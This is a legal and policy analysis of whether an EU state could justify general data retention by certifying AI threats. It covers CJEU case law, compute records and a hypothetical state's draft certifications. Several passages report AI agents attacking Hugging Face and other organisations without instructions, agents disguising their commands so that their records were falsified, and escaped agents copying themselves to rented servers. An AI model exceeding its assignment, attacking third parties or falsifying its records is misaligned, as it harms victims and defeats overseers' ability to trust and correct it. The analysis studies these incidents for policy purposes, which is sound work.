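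A government could fairly say that from 11 to 19 July AI systems were attacking real networks and the people in charge of those systems did not know. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it could not identify the model behind the attack or who was running it. This is close to the situation in which a state might most want records of everyone's communications, because the danger is real and nobody can name a suspect.

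However, OpenAI ended the incident quickly once it understood what was happening. The agents ran on the company's own computers, so its staff could stop the tests and lock away the model that had led the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as a prototype it had never intended to release. This was therefore mostly a failure of supervision. An AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers elsewhere would be harder to stop, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents did that.

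Alliancy's *Cyberattaque contre Hugging Face* presents the case against calling the attack a loss of control. Pierre Delcher, head of threat research at the French security company HarfangLab, considers it the first publicly documented attack carried out essentially by AI agents. But he holds OpenAI responsible, and says that a system connected to the internet was never highly isolated. He is right that better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. For a certification, though, the state must show that a danger exists, and a danger caused by a company's carelessness is still a danger. But because carelessness was the cause, a judge would ask why the government did not first order the company to be more careful.

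OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If they did, switching off one company's computers would no longer be enough to stop the agents. This is probably the best argument that the July events make a worse incident foreseeable. But it is still a prediction, and the incident proves only what agents did when their developer had weakened the safeguards and was not watching closely enough.

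### How far the investigators could see

The intrusion is unusually well documented. The company that caused it, the company that suffered it and an outside group all published accounts, which agree on the essentials. A judge could also find OpenAI's account somewhat more credible because the company was admitting its own failure, and companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves.

The outside investigation was less independent than its title suggests. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, mainly on events between 7 and 13 July. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected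 some decisions about the text.

The researchers also had so many long records of the agents' actions and reasoning, about 1,300, that they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the records were false in places because the agents had learned to disguise the commands they ran. METR found small-scale disguises of this kind in about 7 per cent of the records it checked. In an ordinary cyberattack case, a judge can usually trust the victim's logs once an expert has confirmed them. Here an expert would also have to confirm that the AI had not altered the record.

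According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff, see complete records and search the training data for similar behaviour. A state preparing a certification should want the same access, particularly if its main evidence is a developer's explanation of why its own system misbehaved. The state would get this access more easily from a company within its jurisdiction than from one in California.

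### Other unrequested attacks

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations, some as early as April, during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. In one case a model made a harmful software package that ran on 15 computer systems. The breaches show that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. As evidence, they have the same limitation as the Hugging Face case, because they began in tests that the developer controlled and could have stopped.

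Two sets of tests on Astra give conflicting impressions of whether newer models are safer. OpenAI based its tests on the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face episode and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding computer system instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intend.

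The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a less reassuring result on 28 September. It had tested an early version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment through software that the victims trusted. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

The two results may be consistent, because the tests were different and a more capable model can complete attacks that a weaker one would only have attempted. But a government that filed one result should expect its opponents to file the other. A judge would probably give more weight to the institute's result, since the institute does not sell the model. No real organisation was harmed in either set of tests, so both results are evidence of what the system might do rather than evidence of an event.

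### From an intrusion to a destabilised state

Even the most serious of these incidents was far from threatening the fundamental structures of a country. The named victims of the July attack were technology companies. No hospital lost its records, no bank stopped payments, and Hugging Face's public models were apparently unharmed. Ordinary criminal gangs have often done much more damage with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

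For the government to argue that the same conduct could destabilise a state, several facts would have to be different. The agents would have to enter systems the country depends on, such as its power grid or payment network. They would have to disrupt those systems, not just look around them, and keep doing so for long enough that engineers could not restore service within a few days. They would probably also have to run on computers that no single company could switch off.

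Of these changes, the change of target is easier to imagine. If agents can enter the servers of a company whose staff are experts in AI, they can presumably enter those of some water companies too. The change in behaviour is less certain. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who analysed the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Its aim was to pass a test. It is fair to worry that an agent with a harmless aim may still cause a disaster, for example by shutting down a hospital's network to hide its tracks, but the agents in this attack did not do so.

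Independence from the developer is perhaps the most important change, because it determines whether the threat can continue after it is discovered. The July agents depended on an enormous amount of OpenAI's computing power. If a hostile group or a careless company ran similar agents on rented machines in several countries, nobody might be able to stop them all at once. A certification that described a known case of this would be far stronger than one based on the Hugging Face incident, which would leave the judge to infer that such a case could occur.

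A French official could make this case slightly more easily than most. Cryptoast's *Des modèles IA d'OpenAI s'échappent de leur environnement de test* describes Hugging Face as a Franco-American company, so France could say that AI agents had already attacked a business with French roots. That connection hardly makes this a threat to France, because an attack on one company is not an attack on the state, even if some of its owners or employees are French.

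### The developers' own ratings of the risk

Any government that relied on the developers' evidence would also have to address their conclusions, which are much less alarming than a certification would be. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) states that the company had already rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, its most capable general-access model, as very low. Alignment risk is roughly the danger that a model will act harmfully against its developer's intentions. The company found no new cause for concern in Opus 5.

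Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model was a little less comforting. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes the company as saying that the risk was "very low, but higher than for models" before Claude Mythos Preview. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities highlighted growing risks. Two weeks later, it judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

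An opponent of the certification would show the judge these ratings and ask how the state can call a threat genuine when the people who know the systems best rate the risk very low. The government can reply that the companies want to sell their models, and that they rate them with safeguards in place, while the state may be worried about stolen copies or about competitors that take fewer precautions. It can also point out that Anthropic published the Opus 5 rating six days before disclosing that its models had breached three organisations. The disclosure does not prove the rating wrong, because a very low risk of catastrophe is compatible with some minor intrusions, but it might make a judge trust the company's monitoring less.

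"Very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, so neither side can derive a numerical estimate of the danger from it.

Thezvi argues that the true risk can keep rising until it materialises, and that each year without a disaster is only modest evidence of safety. This is correct, and a quiet 2025 does not show that 2027 will be quiet. But a government could repeat the argument every year whatever happened, so it cannot show that a threat is present now. To show that, the state needs evidence that would have looked different if the threat were absent.

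### Forecasts of catastrophe

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is the most authoritative general account of these dangers. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and governments including those of France, Germany and Ireland nominated members of its advisory panel. An official in one of those countries could therefore present it as more than the opinion of a few worried researchers.

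The report's content would help a government less than its authority. The experts concluded that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, although the systems were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. The experts also disagreed deeply about how likely a loss of control was. The July attack happened five months later, so a government could argue that the conclusion about capabilities is out of date, but it would then be relying mostly on the attack rather than the report.

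Numerical forecasts vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, the median was about 2 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent for the experts and 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters. The two groups debated for months, but their forecasts barely converged.

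The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible and permanent outcome from advanced AI, and more than a third gave at least 10 per cent. Small changes in the question's wording changed the answers. Those who responded may also have been more interested in the subject than those who did not.

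Even if these forecasts were accurate, a judge could learn little from them about the risk to one country while a single retention order is in force. A 5 per cent chance by 2100 is compatible with almost no chance in the next twelve months, or with a chance that grows steadily.

A July 2025 study of AI and biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute is more useful because its estimates are yearly probabilities. The median expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a difficult written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts thought AI would not reach that level before 2030, but further testing indicated that a model had already reached it in the spring of 2025.

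A government could argue that, by the experts' reasoning, the danger is now five times as great. The trial with novices gives reason to doubt that a high test score raises the danger that much. The experts also expected good safeguards to bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4 per cent, which supports safeguards more than it supports keeping records of everyone's calls.

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so their record does not support simply raising or lowering their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Both groups badly underestimated progress, as AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Before the novice trial, however, a group of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of volunteers with AI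 and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core tasks, but the true figures were far lower.

These examples suggest that new AI capabilities have arrived sooner than people expected, though people may have been too quick to assume that such capabilities would change what happens in the physical world. These are too few cases to support a general rule. Nobody can check the estimates of catastrophe in the same way, because the event has not happened and most of the dates they cover are decades away.

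### What European authorities have said

A certification would normally start with an assessment by the state's own services. European authorities' public statements about AI catastrophe are mostly general.

The strongest evidence is a joint declaration by France and Germany on 17 July 2026. Infobae's *Alemania y Francia acuerdan más cooperación en materia de seguridad* (2026) quotes the two governments as agreeing that controlling the consequences of the most advanced AI is fundamental to national and international security. The ministers also discussed the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The declaration came one day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and four days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so it cannot have been a response to the news that AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's tests.

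A French or German official could cite the declaration to show that the government classifies advanced AI as a national security matter. It is much weaker evidence that a threat is genuine and near. In practice, it led to cooperation between the bodies that evaluate AI models, including the French prime minister's national security secretariat and the German AI security institute. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) points out that the declaration included no operational projects or funding. A judge might reasonably ask why the governments had not yet funded work on a threat they considered serious enough to justify general data retention.

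Cyber authorities have dealt with narrower problems. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, issued an opinion on what recent AI advances in mathematics mean for cryptography, which keeps messages and payments secret. The opinion could be very relevant to a certification about attacks on encrypted systems, but hardly to one about biological weapons. The European Commission presented an action plan for the cyber risks of advanced models. Le Monde Informatique called the plan timid in its headline, *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*.

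Two earlier assessments by EU agencies raise a different difficulty because they mainly concern crime, which does not justify general retention. In a 2025 forecast, Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, described a widespread form of fraud, reporting that attackers were using AI in more than 80 per cent of the phishing and similar deception that analysts observed.

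Lecornu's cybersecurity plan of November 2026 is more concrete because it followed real attacks, but it concerns people who use AI. A French official citing loss of control would still need an agency to say that an identified AI system was acting on its own in France or was likely to do so soon.

### How a court might rate the evidence

The ratings below assume that an EU state files each item without secret evidence of its own. Such evidence could change several ratings, especially if it showed that a victim or a likely attacker was in the country. "Current" means that the item concerns models or events from the second half of 2026.

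| Item | What it supports | Independent or self-reported | Tied to the certifying state | Current or dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Tests a capability, without a clear result | Independent, with some funding from an AI industry body | No | Dated, models of mid-2025 |
| Precautionary biological ratings | Doubt about a capability | Self-reported | No | Dated, 2025 |
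| Astra's Critical cyber rating | A capability | Self-reported | Only if the state's own systems are exposed | Current |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | An event and a human actor | Self-reported | Only if a target was in the state | Dated, 2025 |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | An event without a human attacker | Accounts by the developer and the victim, and a partly independent investigation | Slightly, for France | Current, but OpenAI has locked away the main model |
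| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | Events without a human attacker | Self-reported | Only if a victim was in the state | Mostly current, some from spring 2026 |
| UK institute's simulated attacks | A capability and unrequested conduct in tests | Independent of the developer | No | Current |
| Developers' "very low" risk ratings | An opinion against the certification | Self-reported | No | Mid-2026 |
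| International AI Safety Report | Capabilities and expert opinion | Independent | No, worldwide | Partly dated, since it came before the July attack |
| Numerical forecasts of catastrophe | A forecast | Independent | No, worldwide | Dated, 2022 to 2025 |
| Franco-German declaration | An official opinion that AI concerns national security | The governments' own statement | Yes, for France and Germany | Current |
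| Europol and ENISA assessments | Crime, and a forecast about it | Independent of the developers | Only as part of the EU | Dated, 2025 |

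## Which records would be kept, and whether they would help

An official with good evidence of an AI threat would still have to decide which records companies should keep. The obvious choice is traffic and location data about every telephone and internet user, because the Court of Justice wrote its exception for such data. The alternative is the customer files of compute providers, which rent out the chips and data centres developers use to train and run AI systems. These files cover far fewer people and are often more directly relevant to the threat, so a judge applying the strict necessity test would ask why the government had not started with them.

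### What a compute provider knows

A compute provider records who the customer is, how they pay, how many chips they rented and for how many hours. It also has the network addresses from which the customer logged in, and it may log the addresses with which the rented machines exchanged data. It usually does not know what the customer computed. For example, the bill for running sixty-four chips at full speed for a week would be the same whether the customer was training a model to predict the weather or a model to write malicious software.

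The AI developer receives the most revealing records, such as a user's question to a chatbot about how to grow a virus. Telecom companies and compute providers do not normally hold these records, and an order limited to traffic and location data could not cover what the user wrote.

### Which rules apply to each kind of record

Statewatch's *CJEU cases 511/18, 512/18 and 520/18* (2020) reproduces the full judgment in La Quadrature du Net, which deals with both telecom and hosting companies. The ePrivacy Directive covers services that consist "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals", such as telephone calls and internet access. EU legislation has since extended this coverage to messaging and email services that run over the internet. A company that rents out chips conveys signals only as a side effect and is more like a hosting service, which stores and runs other people's material.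 The EU's Digital Services Act gives cloud computing as an example of hosting.

France also required hosting services to keep customers' names, postal and email addresses, and passwords; the method, amount and time of any payment; and the start and end of each connection. These are close to the records an official would want from a compute provider, except that they don't include the number of chips.

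For services outside the ePrivacy Directive, the Court applied Article 23 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets states restrict data protection rights for purposes that include national security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Court applied its findings on telecom data to these services, with the necessary changes, and so banned general and indiscriminate retention for them too.

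That conclusion does not repeat the exception for threats to national security, so an opponent could read it as an absolute ban. The better reading is that the exception also applies to hosting, because the Court carried over all its findings, not only the restrictive ones. The French decrees, which also cover online platforms, depend on this reading. On either reading, a government that wanted the personal data of every compute customer would face a test at least as strict as the one for telephone records.

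### How far the law protects records about companies

Many compute customers are companies, and the General Data Protection Regulation protects only natural persons. The fact that a robotics company rented 4,000 chips in May is not personal data, but the name of the engineer who placed the order is, as is her home network address if she logged in from there. Records about a self-employed programmer are also personal data.

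Companies have more protection for their communications. The preamble to the ePrivacy Directive refers to the "legitimate interests of legal persons", so a company's telephone records come under the directive even when they reveal nothing about an individual. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies Limits On NCAs' Powers To Seize Business Emails*, the Court of Justice held on 16 July 2026 that Article 7 of the Charter protects business emails whatever their content. The Portuguese competition authority, which had seized the emails in the case, could still take them without a court's prior approval, provided a court could fully review the seizure afterwards. For employees' own phones and computers, which may hold private material, the Court required prior review by a court or independent body.

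A state could probably require compute providers to keep records of how much computing power each company used without certifying a threat to national security, because a count of rented chips is not a communication. The duty would still restrict the freedom to conduct a business, and it would have to be proportionate and protect trade secrets. These requirements are much easier to meet than the test in La Quadrature du Net, and the availability of this alternative makes it harder for a government to argue that it had to keep records of everyone's calls.

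### Who may hold the data

The companies must go on holding whichever records the official chooses, because the *Privacy International* judgment bars bulk transfers to the security and intelligence agencies. FRA's *CJEU Case C-623/17 / Judgment* (2020) reproduces the Court's reasoning that passing on the data interferes with privacy regardless of what the agencies do with it. The Court called this interference particularly serious because the agencies could build a profile of each person and people would feel that the state was constantly watching them.

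The Court made no exception for a genuine and present or foreseeable threat, although it made one for retention on the same day. Even a convincing certification could therefore not justify sending the whole country's telephone records to an intelligence service to search for signs of an AI plot. The judgment concerns the ePrivacy Directive, but a bulk transfer of personal data from compute providers would probably fail under Article 23 for the same reasons.

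### Whether the threat can connect everyone's records with the danger

Under paragraph 137 of La Quadrature du Net, a serious threat to national security is enough to connect every user's data with the purpose of retention. The state therefore does not have to explain why it needs any particular user's telephone records.

The Court left the exception subject to the other requirements of Article 52(1) of the Charter, so retention must still genuinely serve its aim. Suppose a foreign navy's submarines are cutting undersea cables. The threat to national security is real, but the telephone records of people on land contain almost no information about it. An order to keep those records would fail as unsuitable, even though paragraph 137 supplies the connection between the records and the threat.

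The government can reply that courts have asked for little proof that retention is useful. Mildebrath and González Vidal quote Škoberne v Slovenia (2024), in which the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that tracing telecommunications traffic could be of considerable importance, although no empirical data had demonstrated it. So a government would probably not need statistics, but it would need to explain believably how the records could help against this particular danger. That is easier to do for people who use AI than for an AI system acting alone.

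### A group preparing a biological attack

Suppose four people, one of whom studied microbiology, plan to release a dangerous pathogen. They rent a workshop, order equipment from several suppliers and use an AI model to correct their mistakes.

Traffic and location data would show that the four were in contact, that they called the suppliers and that their phones were at the workshop on many evenings. These records would not distinguish them from people starting a small brewery. They would become useful if a supplier reported a strange order and the police identified one member. A year of stored data might then lead the police to the other three and to the workshop, and show when the work began. The best argument for general retention is that it preserves records from before anybody knew the group existed.

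A careful group would leave fewer traces. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that some internet messaging services do not collect data about who contacts whom. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, adds that the design of services such as Signal makes it technically impossible to keep such data. If the four used Signal, their phone companies could record that they had used the internet and which masts their phones had connected to, but not that they had messaged each other.

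The government could try to find the group by searching everyone's data for suspicious patterns. The Court allows the state to make providers run such a search while the same kind of threat lasts. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and set in advance, so a self-learning system may not develop them. A person must also check each match. Even a good search would produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand in a country with ten million users, investigators would have to look at about 10,000 innocent people to find four guilty ones. They would also have no earlier AI-assisted biological attack from which to work out the pattern. Stored telephone data are much more useful when investigators already have a lead.

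Compute records would usually help less. If the group used a commercial chatbot, the compute provider's customer would be the AI developer, so the provider's records would not name the group's members. If the group ran a downloaded model on its own computer, there would be no rental to record. A provider would have an account, a payment and a network address only if the group rented chips itself, but a student running the same model for coursework would leave similar records.

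The most useful record in this case is a simple one, showing which subscriber was using a network address at a given time. If the chatbot's developer noticed an alarming conversation, it would have the user's address and the time, and the internet access provider could match these to a subscriber if it had kept that record. States may already order general retention of network addresses to fight serious crime, which includes planning a biological attack, so the government would have to show why it needed more. It could answer that an address leads to only one member of the group, and that finding the other three requires contact and location records. That is reasonable, but those records would help only if the group made ordinary calls or carried phones to the workshop.

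### AI agents on rented servers

Suppose that AI agents have escaped from their developer, copied themselves to rented servers in three EU countries and begun to attack hospitals. They pay for the servers with stolen card details.

Telephone records would show very little, because a server has no mobile phone to locate and its traffic with a hospital is not a phone call. The records could matter if the agents had hired human helpers, such as a contractor who signed a lease or installed equipment. But the agents would probably have contacted the contractor by email or through a freelancing website, and the police could begin with that website.

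The compute records would be much more useful. A hospital's logs would contain the network address of the attacking machine. The false identity would slow investigators down, but the provider that owned the address could still find the account, the other machines on it, the hours they ran and the payments. The provider could also switch the machines off, which matters more here than identifying the attacker. If somebody had controlled the account from a machine at another provider, investigators could continue the trace there.

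The tracing would work only as far as each provider had kept its logs. It would also fail if the agents stopped renting machines and broke into other people's computers, because the customer files would then identify the victims. Even so, when the intruder in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was still unknown, records of who operated the attacking machines would probably have been more useful than any country's telephone records. A government that certified a loss of control without evidence of human helpers would struggle to show that general retention of telephone data was even suitable.

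### How few customers can train a large model

For some AI threats, the state can narrow the records to a small number of customers. A training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations gives an idea of how small. The number of chips it needs follows from a short calculation with the H100, a chip made by Nvidia that is common in AI data centres:

- At its peak, one H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers often use for training.
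- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 per cent of the peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds, in which one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
- Dividing 10²⁵ by 3.1 × 10²¹ gives roughly 3,200 chips.

Such a run takes 3,200 chips × 2,160 hours, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost nearly 14 million dollars. Few customers can rent on that scale, and a provider would very likely notice one that did.

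A state could therefore limit the duty to records about large customers. It might require compute providers to keep detailed records only about customers who use more than 500,000 chip-hours in 90 days, the equivalent of about 230 chips running day and night. A developer who split the training run equally between ten providers would still use about 690,000 chip-hours at each, which exceeds the limit. The same run would take fewer chip-hours on faster chips, so the state would do better to set the limit in operations and update it. Developers who own their chips would not appear in rental records, but the AI Act requires them to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold.

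If the government is concerned that someone might train a dangerous new model, general retention of telephone data clearly fails the strict necessity test. A duty to retain the records of a few large customers would serve the aim better and exclude nearly everyone else's.

### Why the number does not help with finished models

The calculation applies to training. Using a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. A common estimate is two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses at each step) for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a million tokens, which is one fifty-millionth of the training threshold.

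At the speed used above, a single H100 could perform those operations in a little over eight minutes. In practice the work would take longer, and a large model might need several chips to fit in memory. But a group with one rented server could get months of advice from a stolen or downloaded model and stay far below the limit for large customers.

Escaped agents would use more chip-hours because they might run all day, but they could also stay below the limit. Twenty servers with eight chips each would use about 346,000 chip-hours in 90 days. A limit low enough to include them would also include many universities and small companies. One low enough to include the group with a single server would cover almost every customer, which would make the duty general again.

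The government's best argument against narrower measures is that if anybody can misuse a finished model and nobody knows who will, neither how much computing power someone rents nor a list of suspects will identify the right people in advance. A targeted retention duty might therefore miss the attackers, but the government would still have to prove that telephone records would find them.

### The milder tools compared

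| Tool | Against a group preparing a biological attack | Against AI agents on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted retention | Can cover known extremists and areas around sensitive sites, but may miss an unknown group in an ordinary workshop | Can cover large compute customers, but misses small rentals |
| Quick freeze | Useful once there is a lead, but only for data that companies still hold | Useful as soon as a victim reports the attacking address |
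| General retention of identity data and source IP addresses | Can turn an address from a chatbot's logs into a subscriber's name | Can help identify the holder of an attacking connection, though a stolen identity may mislead |
| Information powers under the AI Act | Can show whether a model gives dangerous help, but not who is asking for it | Can show how a known developer lost control, but may not locate the copies |

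Besides places, targeted retention can cover people whose data are likely to reveal even an indirect link with a risk to national security. For AI risks, these could include employees who had access to a stolen model, or customers of a laboratory supplier that had reported suspicious orders. Choosing them would still require some objective reason.

A quick freeze can cover data about a victim, the victim's social or professional circle, and the place where somebody committed or prepared an attack. Its length varies by state, from 30 days in Slovenia (extendable once to 60) to 12 months for specified data in Austria. Compute providers may be less likely to have already deleted the data than telephone companies whose customers pay a flat monthly price, because compute providers have commercial reasons to keep bills and payment details.

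Mildebrath and González Vidal also mention login traps. The police ask an online service to record a suspect's network address at the next login, and the internet provider identifies the subscriber at once. This could identify the user of a flagged chatbot account without anyone having to store a year of data about other users. It would not help against a group that had finished asking questions, or that ran the model on its own computer.

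The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities order a service provider in another member state to preserve or produce stored evidence. It applies only to criminal proceedings, so an intelligence service could not use it without a criminal case. But an attack on hospitals by an AI system would normally lead to a criminal investigation, even if the police did not yet know whether a person was responsible.

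The AI Act lets the Commission demand technical documentation from developers of general-purpose models, including the computing power used for training, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model directly, and can require its developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers that refuse to cooperate.

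These powers have gaps that matter for a certification. The Commission holds them, not a national security service. They apply to developers, so they do not cover a thief who has copied a model or a compute provider whose customer is running it. The Act also mostly does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. But if the danger came from a known laboratory, a judge would expect the state to ask the Commission to act before ordering the retention of everyone's records.

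### The evidence on whether retention works

General retention can be strictly necessary only if it has some benefit that milder tools lack. In their July 2026 briefing for the European Parliament's research service, Mildebrath and González Vidal say there is little, if any, robust quantitative evidence of such a benefit. They cite a 2020 study for the Commission, in which law enforcement bodies could not give reliable figures for how many cases such data had decided. Interviews suggested that the data had been indirectly useful in some cases.

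The briefing also reports what it calls a first academic study of retention's effect on crime, published in 2026 and covering 11 member states from 2000 to 2019. Total crime fell significantly after states introduced retention. The fall began at least a year later and grew over time. It appeared to come from deterrence, because people believed the state could trace them, rather than from more arrests and prosecutions.

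This is weak evidence that retention would help prevent an AI catastrophe, though a government could cite it to show that retention has some effect. A fall in total crime mostly reflects common offences, and a group willing to release a pathogen may be harder to deter than a burglar. There is no obvious reason why telephone records would deter an AI system. The delay is also a problem, because a temporary order might end before the effect began, and keeping the order in force long enough would bring it closer to the permanent retention that the Court forbids.

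Figures from member states under the former Data Retention Directive suggest that investigators mostly want recent data. About 90 per cent of the data they requested were no more than six months old, and about 70 per cent were no more than three months old. These figures cover ordinary police work, so they do not rule out a need for older records after a long-planned attack, but they do suggest that a government should explain why it needs a full year of records.

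The lack of statistics does not prove that retention fails, because major attacks are rare and nobody can easily count the plots that investigators would have missed without the records. But the state must show that a restriction is necessary, and for AI it would have no history of solved cases to make up for weak statistics.

### Keeping the categories of data apart

La Quadrature du Net II (2024) opened a possible route to general retention that does not require a threat to national security. The case concerned HADOPI, a French authority that pursued people who shared copyrighted films and music online. According to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, the authority sent internet providers several million automated requests a year to identify the people behind IP addresses. These requests looked unlawful under the Court's earlier reasoning, because copyright infringement is not normally a serious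 crime and IP addresses can reveal what a person does online.

The Court answered that keeping IP addresses strictly separate from other data can prevent the interference from being serious, because an authority can then learn who used an address without learning what else that person did. eucrim's *Spotlight ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes this as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. Other commentators read it either as a complete reversal or as a ruling on one unusual French system. Rojszczak argues that the interference remains serious because authorities can combine data, and that the Court gave this ability too little weight.

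In Académie Fiscale, a case about the parts of Belgium's 2022 law that deal with fraud, malicious use of networks and network security, Advocate General Szpunar proposed extending this reasoning to all traffic and location data. His reasons are partly practical. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) explain in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* that he fears the existing rules force companies to keep a separate set of data for each purpose, which increases the risk of leaks and misuse. In France and Denmark, retention for national security has in effect become permanent, which makes the overlap between these sets worse.

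The Irish law firm Matheson's *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* describes a shift in focus from which data companies keep to how they keep them. It says Irish law requires appropriate security and limits access, but does not expressly require companies to separate the categories of data. If the Court followed Szpunar, a state's existing security rules would therefore not be enough for it to use the new route. The state would probably have to pass new legislation, and companies would have to rebuild some of their systems.

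Berthélémy, of EDRi, and Lund, of the Danish group IT-Pol, urge the Court to reject the proposal. They point out that the Court has always treated storage as an interference in its own right. They also accuse Szpunar of solving a real problem by lowering the level of protection. They argue that the rules became complicated because the Court kept adding exceptions, and that a clear ban would be simpler. They doubt that states would respect the new limits, because the areas Belgium chose for its "targeted" retention cover almost the whole country.

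The 2020 judgment strongly supports their point about storage. The point has been less decisive since 2024, when the Court accepted that how data is stored can make an interference less serious. But IP addresses are a narrow category, and a list of everybody's calls or movements reveals a good deal even when a company stores it separately from other data. Szpunar's extension is therefore much harder to defend than the 2024 ruling. The Court had not given judgment when Berthélémy and Lund published their reply on 20 November 2026.

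Finding the subscriber behind an IP address in a chatbot's logs is one of the most useful searches for a government worried about AI, and the 2024 ruling already covers it. Szpunar's proposal would add data, but not in a form investigators could use to reconstruct the group of four in the workshop.

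## Writing, reviewing and renewing an order based on AI risk

Marovia is an invented EU member state with eight million people. Its retention law copies the conditions set in La Quadrature du Net. In December 2026, its interior minister is considering three draft certifications, each of which would support a retention order from 15 December 2026 to 14 December 2027. The events abroad that the drafts mention are real.

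### A draft on weapons uplift

- Threat: an extremist group uses an AI model to make a biological weapon and releases it in a Marovian city.
- Evidence: developers' precautionary biological ratings of 2025; OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for Astra; the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude; and the expert estimate that AI could raise the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic to 1.5 per cent.
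- Link to Marovia: in October 2026 police found a chatbot's advice on growing a dangerous bacterium on the laptop of a man in an extremist group.
- Data: traffic and location data of all telephone and internet users, which providers would keep for twelve months.

A judge would first ask whether this bacterium could cause harm on a national scale. If it could not, the minister has probably certified a serious crime rather than a threat to national security.

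The judge would then ask whether AI really helps anyone to make the weapon, and most of the evidence does not show that. The biological ratings record the developers' doubts, the Astra rating is about a different kind of attack, and the espionage campaign involved no weapon. The remaining evidence is the laptop, and the judge would ask whether a microbiologist has checked the advice, whether the man has any training, equipment or money, and whether anyone else in the group knew. If the minister's lawyer has to answer no each time, the judge would very likely refuse the order, because the police have only one suspect and can freeze his data.

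A few more facts could reverse that result. Suppose a government laboratory had followed the advice and found that it solved a problem on which untrained people usually fail, a supplier had delivered an incubator to someone using a false name, and the man had mentioned in his messages three partners the police could not identify. The minister could then show a capability, a group with some means, and a reason to need the records of people nobody yet suspects. A judge might well uphold that order, though perhaps for six months instead of twelve.

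### A draft on loss of control

- Threat: AI agents that nobody controls disrupt Marovia's hospitals, payment systems or power grid.
- Evidence: the intrusion into Hugging Face; the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed; the UK institute's simulated attacks; and the survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome.
- Link to Marovia: ministries and hospitals use models from both developers, and companies in the country rent out chips on which escaped agents could run.
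- Data: traffic and location data of all users, and the customer and connection records of every compute provider.

This draft has one advantage over the draft on weapons, because the minister can point to AI systems that attacked real organisations without instructions and the judge does not have to imagine the conduct. But the developers ended those incidents, and the minister knows of no agents still running. The paragraph about Marovia would also apply equally to every other member state, because hospitals everywhere use these models.

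The judge would probably stop there. If the judge went on, the choice of data would be a problem, because the minister has not explained how telephone records would help find a program on a server. The compute records are more suitable, but the draft covers every customer, including a student who rents one chip for an afternoon.

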